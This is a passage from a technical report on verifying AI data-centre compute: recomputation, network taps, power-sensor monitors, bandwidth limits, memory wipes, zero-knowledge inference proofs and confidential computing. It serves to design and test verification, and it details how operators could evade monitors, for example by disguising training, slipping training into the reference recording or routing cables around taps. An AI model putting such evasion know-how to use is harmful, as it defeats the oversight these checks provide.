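These repeats take much more computing than repeats of inference. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps with a checkpoint every 100, which makes 1,000 intervals, and the developer secretly changed the data in ten of them. Repeating 20 intervals would take 2% of the computing used for the original run but have only an 18% chance of including a changed one. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the same tampering would affect 100 of 10,000 intervals. The verifier could repeat 300 of them, using 3% of the original computing, and have a 95% chance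 of including a changed one. But a checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, with the running averages that the training software needs, takes around 10 terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 100 petabytes. A developer that could repeat its own run exactly might keep fewer checkpoints and regenerate the others on request.

Exactness also matters more in training, because each step builds on the previous one. A developer could shift the weights slightly in every interval, stay within the tolerance each time, and still end up with a noticeably different model.

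Other researchers have used a second full run instead of samples. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), an auditor who suspects cheating trains the whole model again. If the final weights differ, the two parties compare the middle of their runs, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 100,000 steps, they need about 17 comparisons to find the first step where the runs differ. To prevent rounding from causing false disputes, the original trainer has to store its rounding decisions, which Badash and colleagues say takes a lot of space. *Verde* (2025) narrows the dispute further, to a single operation within the step, so the referee who settles it needs very little computing power. Repeating the full run may suit a company that pays a cloud provider to adapt a model, but few auditors could afford to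 repeat a run that cost $100 million.

Verified training is therefore further off than verified inference. Until it is ready, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests relying on audits of finished models.

### Network taps and the Amodo pilot

In all these schemes, the prover writes the records. A hospital can compare them with the answers it received, but a rival state is not a customer, so it has no answers to compare them with. A *network tap* can give it traffic to compare instead, by copying what passes through a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, the tap can split off part of the light.

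In the design from *A system overview*, the taps hash the traffic and the verifier receives only the signed hashes, while the prover keeps the readable copy. The verifier later picks some of the traffic at random. The prover must supply the readable copy of that traffic, which has to match the hashes, and a secure facility repeats the computation that supposedly produced it. If the prover had invented its records, the repeated computation would not produce the data that actually left the building.

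Cankaya and colleagues place the taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. The taps have to cover every link there and add as little delay as possible. They make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the building, but they do not prevent the work itself. Taps between the servers would also capture intermediate results. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya considers it possible to add either kind to any AI data centre. According to *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, all the added equipment together will probably have to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, to be politically and commercially acceptable.

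Amodo is building a pilot that puts these parts together on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps copy the traffic, and the system uses DiFR to check repeated samples of it. The H200 is an ordinary commercial chip, so success would suggest that operators could add such checks to existing data centres. But when Amodo described the pilot in summer 2026, it was still being built, and Amodo reported no detection rate, false alarm rate or measurement of how much the taps slow the servers. For now, the evidence that DiFR works comes from the laboratory tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

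Amodo has also published an assessment of what a complete system would need. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the assessment found significant progress on the algorithms but rated several practical tasks as not on track. These include securing the servers that repeat the work, making sure the taps are installed correctly, and physical security. A prover that could alter the repeat server, or run one cable around the taps, would not need to defeat DiFR. Nobody had yet started testing recomputation against determined attackers.

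In an 18-month project, the startup Lucid Computing plans to build complete recomputation prototypes for independent experts to attack in its partners' research clusters. Its own first system will have only 16 H100s, and the company says that scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem.

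## Detect undeclared work with sensors and hardware limits

Work that the operator leaves out of the records still uses electricity. A large training run also needs heavy traffic between chips and storage for its changing weights. A verifier can measure the electricity and restrict the traffic and storage.

### What electricity reveals

A chip must draw current to compute, and the verifier can measure that current with its own sensor clamped around a power cable. Chips also report their own power use, but *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) warns that the operator controls the software that reads those figures. The operator could replay readings from an authorised job while running a hidden one.

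Total energy use is a poor measure of how much computing a machine has done. In Kimpson and colleagues' tests on an A100, the most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, mainly because of the number format. An operator can therefore run the declared work in a way that uses less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. Besides the 41% shown to be possible in the tests, Kimpson and colleagues calculate a worst case in which the hidden work equals 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The declared work takes 42% of the time, and the hidden work runs for the other 58% in a format that is twice as fast (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). If the verifier repeated the declared work and measured its energy, the worst case would fall to 34%. But the verifier would have to know the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that is ready for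 use.

The way a chip's current changes over time gives more information about the kind of work it is doing. When training updates the weights, it mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference has no such step. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip running 17 AI models and 25 other workloads. Their detector told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been fitted to. They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28–69%. They fitted the detector to three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the hardest one. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised that to at least 98%.

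A detailed recording may also expose secrets, since attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and even the weights of models. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their detector worked nearly as well with 1/256 as many measurements, so the parties could agree on a slower sensor. In *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI considers a coarse signal an advantage between countries that fear losing commercial secrets.

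### A monitor fitted only to permitted work

Gargiulo and Kulp's detector needed examples of forbidden work, and work disguised in a new way might not resemble any of them. Scher and Thiergart had proposed recording the permitted work instead and flagging everything that differs from it. Kimpson tested this approach in a November 2026 experiment.

Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or doing inference with a small model of 168 million weights. A program summarised each five-second window in 25 numbers. Kimpson fitted a statistical model called an isolation forest only to permitted work, which was idling, reading prompts and writing answers. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each window is separated from the rest. Unusual windows need fewer splits and get a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of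 windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work. The monitor examined a new window every second and raised an alarm when three of the last five windows were above the threshold.

The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows of prohibited training, including training under five kinds of disguise. As a continuous monitor, it caught 188 hidden episodes, some only about five seconds long, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began. For the others, the median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

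These results are strong, but nobody had tuned the disguises to defeat this monitor, and Kimpson did not test the disguise that had given Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. An alarm shows only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, and an honest operator who forgot to declare a new service could also set it off.

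### Who should record the permitted work

The monitor is only as good as its reference, which consists of the recordings used to fit the model and to set the threshold. Kimpson tried several faulty references:

| Reference | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes detected | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
| Only the writing of answers recorded | Alarm already active when 164 of the 188 episodes began | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
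| Idling used to set the threshold but not to fit the model | All 188 episodes missed | No alarms |
| Some training mixed into the threshold recording | Hardest disguised run missed | No alarms |

The constant alarms in the second case make the mistake obvious, although they are useless for finding training. In the last two cases the verifier would notice nothing wrong. The model had been fitted without examples of idling, so it scored idling as unusual, which pushed the threshold so high that training fell below it. An operator could produce the same effect deliberately by training during the recording. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to 340 windows of permitted work was enough to hide the hardest disguised run. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a test using only undisguised training would not have revealed the problem.

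The operator therefore should not make the recording alone. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier make it on its own chips, but that recording would then have to match signals from chips in another building, which Kimpson did not test. A joint recording on the operator's chips is probably better. The verifier could pick the time, have the machine restarted with empty memory, and let the operator load only the declared software and model. Each side should keep a copy in case they later dispute an alarm. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template have a similar problem, because they first need to know that the template is a real warhead.

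The verifier should record the reference over more than one session. In Kimpson, a monitor that used about four minutes of inference as its reference flagged 29% of the inference recorded on other days. The verifier should also run known training from time to time, including kinds that look much like the declared work, to check that the monitor still responds.

### From one chip to 100,000

At a site with 100,000 chips, one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,400 alarms an hour. If each alarm took one minute to check, 190 people would have to work without a break to keep up.

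If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, one alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour for the whole site, with 95% confidence. Nobody yet knows the rate for busy chips to within a factor of ten. The chip ran inference for only 28 minutes of the test, and the alarm came while it was idle. Seeing no alarms in those 28 minutes still allows a rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour for the site.

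Large training runs last weeks, so a verifier looking for them can let evidence build up over a day instead of reacting within three seconds. It can set the threshold so that each chip has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in that day. The site would then produce about 100 false alarms a day instead of some 270,000, but short jobs would be more likely to escape detection.

Combining signals also reduces false alarms. Suppose a second sensor on each chip also gives one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and inspectors respond only when both sensors on a chip raise an alarm within a minute. If the errors are independent, the site would have about 43 of these joint false alarms an hour. The verifier could also ignore alarms from isolated chips and wait for alarms from hundreds of connected ones, since a large run needs many chips at once. But a software update might change the current on every chip on the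 same morning, and then the errors would not be independent.

Inspectors can follow up an alarm with simple checks first. They can ask which declared job was running at the time and rerun it on the same chip with the sensor attached. If the alarm returns, the declared job probably caused it and the reference needs updating. If it does not, they can compare the job's records with data from the network taps before asking for wider access.

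A single meter on the building's power supply would avoid the need for 100,000 separate monitors. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With a 1% false alarm rate per five-minute window, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined the evidence from a whole day, with a target of 0.1% false alarms. The best disguise they found hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows, but only 13% of disguised runs escaped detection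 when the day's evidence was combined. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

All of this evidence comes from single chips or simulations. Gargiulo and Kulp's results and Kimpson's each come from one H200, and the building meter has been tested only on artificial data. A test in a full data centre would have to show at least four things:

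- The false alarm rate is low during weeks of ordinary, varied customer work. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one per 1,000 chip-hours, the verifier needs about 3,000 chip-hours without an alarm. Even that rate would allow 100 alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips.
- The signal survives the power supplies, cooling and batteries between the chips and the meter. A battery could smooth out the rhythm of training, in which case the verifier would need another meter between the battery and the chips.
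- The monitor can distinguish training from honest work with a similar rhythm, such as large batches of inference that run in step.
- It still works when skilled opponents know how it operates and train on only some of the chips.

Meters inside a site may also miss a room that the operator has wired separately. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) suggests comparing their readings with the power the site draws from the grid, though this would not reveal a private generator.

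### Limit the traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can also slow undeclared training down instead of detecting it. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups, or *pods*, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between them. They aim to make large training runs take perhaps 100 times as long while leaving enough capacity for inference.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a rack with computing power equal to about 100 H100s. Its high-speed links to other racks can carry around 400 gigabytes a second, but the text it handles needs only about 20 kilobytes a second. The verifier could remove the fast cables and limit the remaining connection to 100 kilobytes a second. Sending an update to a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would then take 116 days instead of 2.5 seconds. The operator cannot exceed a link's capacity, and inspectors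 can see whether a cable is missing, though they would still have to look for hidden cables and radio links. Customers would lose services that send images or video unless the parties allowed more traffic for those.

Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Each group of chips can train its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), combining them every *H* steps instead of every step reduces communication by a factor of *H*. In the simulations of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), such a method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than standard training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that participants trained over the internet, with upload speeds of at most 110 megabits a second. Each round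 of training needed about 70 seconds of communication.

So a limit set at the speed of a good home connection would achieve little. A limit of 100 kilobytes a second is about 137 times stricter than the one in *Covenant-72B* and could stretch those 70 seconds to as much as 2.7 hours. Even that may not stop reinforcement learning, which uses much of its computing to generate practice answers, a task that needs little traffic between racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* therefore doubts that bandwidth limits would slow training much on their own. It recommends adding at least one stronger measure, such as accounting for more than 95% of the computing or wiping the memory every few minutes.

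The verifier accounts for a site's computing by rerunning a sample of the declared requests and measuring the chip-hours and memory they use. If all the declared requests need 9,600 of the site's 10,000 chip-hours, at most 4% is left for anything else. An operator could try to inflate the declared requests' chip-hours by declaring inefficient software, so the verifier also has to know how fast efficient software could do the same work.

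### Check that the memory is empty

An operator training a model in secret has to store the updated weights somewhere between steps. If the verifier can have all the memory erased and then allow only approved models back in, the hidden progress is lost. The verifier can't rely on the operator's word that everything was erased, so researchers have developed protocols called *proofs of secure erasure*.

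*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) dates the earliest software protocol for memory erasure to 2010. The verifier sends as much random data as the memory can hold and later asks for it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a machine that returns all of it has no room for anything else. Sending enough data to fill a rack, about 500 terabytes, would take two to three hours over a typical fast link, according to Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*.

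Amodo instead has the machine fill its own memory from a short starting code, with each value depending on earlier ones. The verifier then asks for randomly chosen values and allows about a millisecond for each reply. In that time the processor in Amodo's tests could perform about 41,000 of the necessary calculations, but computing a missing value would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must have stored the value, unless another computer supplied it. Early protocols ruled out such help by isolating the machine. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proved that isolation is unnecessary if communication with the helper is slow enough. All connected machines must also be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move hidden data from one to another.

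Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping the working memory of one server in an Nvidia GB200 rack would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks too could push the total above 24 hours, because the disk in the tests averaged about 160 megabytes a second instead of the advertised 4,000. Operators might avoid this delay by keeping disks outside the racks. Some memory must also stay unwiped so that the machine can run the wipe. Amodo expects to reduce this to less than one gigabyte, but a small model can fit in that space. One gigabyte is only 0.005% of the chip memory in a 19-terabyte rack, which is why *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that more than 99.99% must be wiped.

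A hardware approach might avoid these interruptions. Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small chip with an open design beneath the memory to observe the data going in and out. This would require new AI chips, so it could not help with those already installed.

If each wipe takes 43 minutes, wiping every few minutes is impossible, but less frequent wipes could still be useful together with a bandwidth limit. At 100 kilobytes a second, a hidden three-gigabyte model would take more than eight hours to load, so a wipe every four hours would erase it before it finished loading. However, the wipes would take 18% of the machine's time, and a 100-megabyte model could still load between wipes, in 17 minutes.

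## Check secret models and data without revealing them

An electrical current sensor can show that a chip is running inference, but not which model wrote a hospital's patient summary or whether that model passed a safety test. Evidence of either has to come from the weights, the test questions or the customer's data, and their owners will rarely give them to a verifier. Recomputation has the same problem because someone has to load the weights onto hardware the verifier trusts.

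Three methods let the parties check secret material without handing it to each other. They differ mainly in where the secrets go and what the parties have to trust.

| Method | Where the weights go | What the parties must trust | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | They stay with the prover | The mathematics, and the programs that make and check the proof | Dozens of times the GPU cost of ordinary inference, at best |
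| Confidential computing with attestation | Into a protected part of a chip | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to whoever holds the machine | Close to ordinary inference |
| Neutral data centre | Into a building that both sides oversee | The joint guards and the equipment inside | Ordinary inference, plus the cost of the site |

### How a proof can hide the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secrets behind it. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, describes how a company could use one to sell answers from a secret model:

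1. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights.
2. A customer sends a request.
3. The company runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, without seeing the weights.

Checking can take far less work than running the model. A model spends most of its time multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices, and a verifier can test a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose the input is a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weights are a table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random number *z*, multiplies the four entries of the product by 1, *z*, *z*² and *z*³, and adds them up. With *z* = 10, the total is

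19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539.

The verifier can also calculate this total from the two original tables. It combines each column of the input with the matching row of the weights:

(1 + 3 × 100) × (5 + 6 × 10) + (2 + 4 × 100) × (7 + 8 × 10) = 19,565 + 34,974 = 54,539.

If the company had written 51 instead of 50, the first total would have been 55,539 and the check would have failed. In this example, a wrong product can pass for at most three values of *z*. Real systems choose *z* from so many values that the chance of picking one that lets a wrong product pass is negligible. For two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the test takes a few million multiplications instead of a billion.

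The company must commit to its answer before it learns *z*, or it could construct a wrong product that passes the test for that value. Wang's system calculates *z* by hashing what the company has already committed to, so the company cannot choose it and the two sides don't need to exchange messages. The verifier in the example could see both tables, but the real proof runs the same test on hidden values tied to the commitment, and the customer learns only that the totals agree. Cryptographers call a short proof of this type a *zkSNARK*.

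### Earlier systems

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using zkSNARKs to verify test results. A developer would publish a score with a proof that a model with fixed, secret weights had achieved it, so customers could check the score instead of trusting the developer.

The first language models for which researchers could prove inference were small. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in less than 25 seconds. That proof covered a single token, according to *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that proves whole answers. This system reached about 174 tokens a minute with GPT-2 and 86 with Google's Gemma 3, and a customer could check the result in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

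Wang had meanwhile adapted DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, so that its calculations used only whole numbers. Wang's system splits each layer into small pieces, proves them separately and merges the proofs into one. But in February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the best proofs were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models.

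The startup Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical. Its system could handle 16,000 tokens at a time and had to round the numbers in matrix multiplications to integers, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. The company took its measurements on a single H100 and described them as alpha results.

### FlashProve

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a free prototype that its staff built with researchers from institutions including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The company had publicly committed to developing such a tool. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights.

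Before serving any requests, the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. After the model answers a request, a GPU produces the proof. On one H100 with 24 processor cores, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Pogorelec (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

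Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only other system to have proved inference with Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve is about 5,700 times as fast, though the two systems may not have used the same hardware.

*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three design choices. Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, and the proof has to cover only those. FlashProve works on finished answers, so it can process many tokens at once instead of one after another. It also loads the weights from the computer's main memory one section at a time, so a single 80-gigabyte chip can handle a model that would not fit on it.

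The customer has to wait for the proof. FlashProve reaches its full speed by processing 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request takes about one minute but uses the GPU much less efficiently, at 17 tokens a second. For many customers, the bigger obstacle is the limit of 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words of English. That is too short for a long patient file or the record of an AI agent that had worked for hours.

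Anthropic described the release as "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory had plans to deploy FlashProve, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

### What it costs to prove a sample

Pogorelec compares FlashProve's GPU time per token with that of vLLM, a common inference program, running Maverick on eight H100s. FlashProve used about 72 times as much across the test runs, and about 94 times as much as vLLM did at the heaviest load. The comparison is approximate because vLLM ran an 8-bit version of the model, while FlashProve used weights rounded to 4 bits.

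With that much overhead, hardly any provider would prove every answer, but a provider could prove a random sample. If the sampled answers are of average length, the overall overhead is the overhead for a proved answer multiplied by the share of answers proved.

| Share of answers proved | Added GPU time |
|---|---|
| All | 7,200–9,400% |
| 1 in 100 | 72–94% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7–9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7–0.9% |

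Proving one answer in 100 would nearly double a provider's GPU bill, but proving one in 1,000 might be tolerable for a service whose customers care about the result.

A large provider may need to prove a much smaller share than that. As with recomputation, if 1% of answers are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. FlashProve could prove 300 full-length requests in about 47 minutes on one H100, which would cost a few dollars to rent. The customer would download 5.6 gigabytes of proofs. Checking them one at a time would take 85 minutes, but a single processor thread can check a proof in 21 seconds, so 24 threads working separately might finish in about five minutes.

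Here too, the customer must choose the samples after receiving the answers. The contract should also treat a missing proof as a failed one. Otherwise, a provider that had used another model could blame the missing proof on a technical fault.

### Paper, formal proof and running code

A customer who relies on FlashProve also has to trust whoever wrote its code. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped write it, and Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs.

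FlashProve exists as a paper, a Lean version and the code that runs. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the three match. Someone has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the paper's intended meaning, and the team supplies a visual tool to help.

The release contains two programs for checking proofs. One is written in Lean and is slow, but the formal proof establishes that it accepts only what the security theorem covers. The other is written in C++ and is faster. The two agreed on every test proof, but the fast one could still be wrong on a rare input that the tests missed. A customer could use the fast program routinely and the slow one in a dispute.

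The provider's program for making proofs has not been formally verified, so people have to audit its code. A mistake in the program should not cause a correct checker to accept a false answer, but it could let a proof reveal something about the weights, because their secrecy depends on the program hiding them correctly. The provider therefore has as much reason as the customer to want an audit.

### What a proof of inference leaves open

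A valid proof shows that an answer came from the model the developer committed to, but that model may still be dangerous. Somebody has to test it, and should ask for proofs during the test to confirm that the answers come from the same weights that customers will use. A proof of inference also does not show how the developer trained those weights or on what data.

According to Razzaq, one use Anthropic proposes is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference, or serving only approved models. The regulator would need more than proofs of individual answers to do this. Suppose a data centre proves that an approved model wrote 1,000 answers on Monday. Its chips could still have spent the rest of the day training something else. If the operator proved every answer at FlashProve's overhead, the proofs alone would take up about 99% of the GPU time. It would take less computation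 to record everything that leaves the building with network taps and demand proofs for a random sample. The regulator would still need power sensors or an account of the chip-hours to find work whose results stayed inside.

The statement to be proved should also cover the whole prompt. Otherwise, the provider could add a hidden instruction, such as to recommend a certain drug, and still prove that the right model wrote the answer. Pal and colleagues point out that when words are chosen at random, a provider can claim to have drawn any word to which the model gave some chance. The parties should therefore fix the random seed in advance and include the choice of words in the proof.

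FlashProve protects the provider's weights but not the customer's data, because the provider has to read the prompt to answer it. For the same reason, it cannot keep a verifier's test questions secret from the provider.

Pal and colleagues study the opposite case, where the weights are public and the customer's prompt is secret. The customer encrypts the prompt in a way that still lets the provider run the model on it, and inserts a few extra tokens at random positions. The provider cannot tell which tokens were added. The customer already knows what scores the correct model would give for those tokens and compares them with the scores the provider returns. In tests on small Llama and Qwen models, honest runs differed from one another by at most 10.9 on the researchers' scale. One step of further training changed the scores by at least 471, and rounding the weights to 8 bits changed them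 by at least 3,499.

This check adds very little computing to the private inference it relies on, but its guarantee is weaker than that of a zero-knowledge proof. With a prompt of 100 tokens and three extra tokens, a provider that skipped one token at random would pass about 97% of the time. Skipping one token would save almost no computing, so the check may be enough protection against a provider trying to cut costs, but perhaps not against a saboteur who wants to alter the answer.

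### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing can protect the weights, the customer's data and a secret test at the same time, and needs much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof. It runs the code in a protected part of a chip that the machine's operator is not meant to read or alter. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes the information needed to check its signatures.
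2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads.
3. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. This report is the *attestation*.
4. The verifier checks that a genuine chip signed the report and that the hashes match software that both sides have approved.
5. Each side sends its data in encrypted form, which only the protected part of the chip can read. The approved software runs, and only the agreed result comes out.

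The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old report after changing the software. The hashes help only if both sides know what the approved software does, so each should be able to read the source code, build the program independently and get the same hash.

Processors and some AI chips, including recent ones from Nvidia, already have these features. In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chip, Zhu and colleagues found that the protection slowed most requests to language models by less than 7%. A hospital could use it to check which model reads its patient files and to keep those files hidden from the company that runs the server.

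The hospital would have to trust the chip maker. A maker that kept copies of the signing keys could produce a valid report for software that never ran, and its government might order it to. The maker could also have made a mistake in the design. These risks may be acceptable when the hospital buys from an ordinary supplier, because the supplier would have to defeat a large chip company's security to save some money on inference.

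Between rival states, however, the state being checked usually holds the machine and can give its best engineers months alone with it. Harack doubts that confidential computing would withstand a great power, because companies designed it for commercial use. Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 exclude sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze. Researchers have broken several generations of such protections, and physical access has generally made this easier.

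### A trial with secrets on several sides

The trial by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic shows how such an exchange can work when the parties cooperate. OpenMined develops tools for using data without seeing it. The institute tests AI models for the British government, and Anthropic has models it does not want to hand over.

The trial tested whether organisations could use each other's private data under rules they had all inspected. The parties could read the code before running it on data from more than one organisation. According to Harack, this achieved *mutual privacy*, in which each party keeps some data from the other. Hardware that supports secret computation made this possible. An institute could use the same arrangement to test a secret model with secret questions and receive only a score.

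Harack concludes that organisations could apply the approach at scale today. A developer could use it to show that its training data contains no dangerous knowledge, or to give auditors deeper access than a chat window without letting them copy the weights. Harack reports no measurements of speed or cost and no attempt to break the protection. The trial is good evidence that willing organisations can agree on code and run it, but it does not show how well the method would resist a prover determined to cheat.

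The agreed code must also limit how much its output reveals. A pass or fail reveals at most one bit about the secret data, but a score between 0 and 1 with four decimal places could reveal about 13 bits. A verifier that designed its tests to extract information could learn up to about 13,000 bits from 1,000 runs. That is far less than a set of model weights contains, but more than enough for a password. The parties should therefore agree on the number of runs as well as the form of the answer.

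A prover that fails the test cannot show that the questions were unfair, because it cannot see them. The parties could name a few experts in advance who may read the questions and answers if a result is disputed. This would bring back some of the human access that the technology was supposed to avoid, but only for disputed results.

### A data centre that both sides guard

Harack's reply to the weakness of present hardware is *verifiable confidential computing*, which would keep a prover's work private and also let the prover show later what it did. One version, which Harack and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines cryptographic commitments with a neutral data centre:

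1. The prover runs its work in its own data centre, on equipment that makes commitments to the data as it goes.
2. The verifier receives the commitments, which reveal nothing about the data.
3. When a check is due, the prover brings the relevant data and weights to a secure data centre that both sides oversee.
4. The equipment there checks that the material matches the earlier commitments.
5. It runs the agreed tests, which may include the verifier's own secret questions, and releases only the result.

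The prover cannot submit a harmless model for testing in place of the one it used, because the harmless model would not match the commitments. However, the verifier must trust the equipment that made the commitments on the prover's site. If a device missed one cable, it would commit to an incomplete record, and checks at the neutral centre would not reveal the gap.

Securing the building could make up for some weaknesses in the chips inside it. A chip with a hidden function for sending out secrets can't get them out of the building if guards from both sides control every cable, block radio signals and search everyone who leaves. The parties could also run each test on two computers, one with American chips and the other with Chinese chips, and accept the result only if both agree. A false result would then go undetected only if the rival's chip produced the same one.

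A centre for testing finished models need not be large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, or two ordinary servers. Guards, shielding and equipment inspections would probably cost more than the computers. A centre that repeated parts of large training runs would need many more chips.

The prover still takes a risk that a zero-knowledge proof would avoid, because its weights have to leave its premises. If the host country sent soldiers in, or guards from the other side bribed an engineer, the model could be stolen. The prover could reduce the damage by bringing encrypted copies, keeping part of the key with its own guards and having the equipment wipe its memory when someone opens a door. The verifier would want similar protection for its questions, and both sides would need to agree on what happens if an alarm interrupts a test.

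No such system is ready for use in a treaty. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that algorithms may improve quickly and that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work. In 2026 Harack still expected a more complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Both estimates depend on governments and companies paying for the work, so they describe how long it might take after a decision to begin.

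### Purpose-built chips and the fear of hidden functions

The scheme by Harack and colleagues needs new, narrow-purpose verification hardware in the prover's data centre. Other proposals build the controls into AI chips or seal them into the same enclosure as the chips. Their supporters often call the result a *governable chip*.

In 2025 Petrie and colleagues proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG. A small extra processor would monitor how the AI chip is used and check that this follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure would protect both from tampering. The parties could update the rules later, and anyone could inspect the design. The processor might, for example, count the operations in a training run and sign the total, or stop the run at a set limit.

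A simpler idea is to give each chip a licence that expires. The chip would work for, say, a month and then need a new signed licence. A smuggled chip, or one whose owner had turned inspectors away, would stop working without the verifier having to find it.

Whoever signs the licences could also switch off honest customers' chips. If only the US government had the signing key, it could shut down a Chinese data centre during a crisis over Taiwan, or a German one during a trade dispute. Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026, though no such device was involved. A hidden function might also shut down a chip without using the licence system, or copy secret data. Suspicion of hidden functions is hard to dispel, as the Chinese regulator's questions about Nvidia's H20 show, and a chip openly designed partly to control its owner would attract more suspicion.

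Designers can make the mechanism less threatening. The chip could record and sign what it does without being able to stop anything, which leaves enforcement to the parties. If it needs that ability, any new rule could require signatures from both governments, so neither could impose one alone. The verification part could be a separate device, simple enough for each country's engineers to examine fully or manufacture themselves. This is easier for a small device that only hashes and signs data than for an AI chip with billions of transistors.

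Engineers could also take apart a random sample of the chips and compare them with the published design. If a maker had secretly changed 2% of a large delivery, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. The engineers would still need a reliable way to scan a finished AI chip for changes, which does not exist yet. The comparison would also miss a hidden function that the maker had put into the published design itself, so somebody would have to find it by studying the design.

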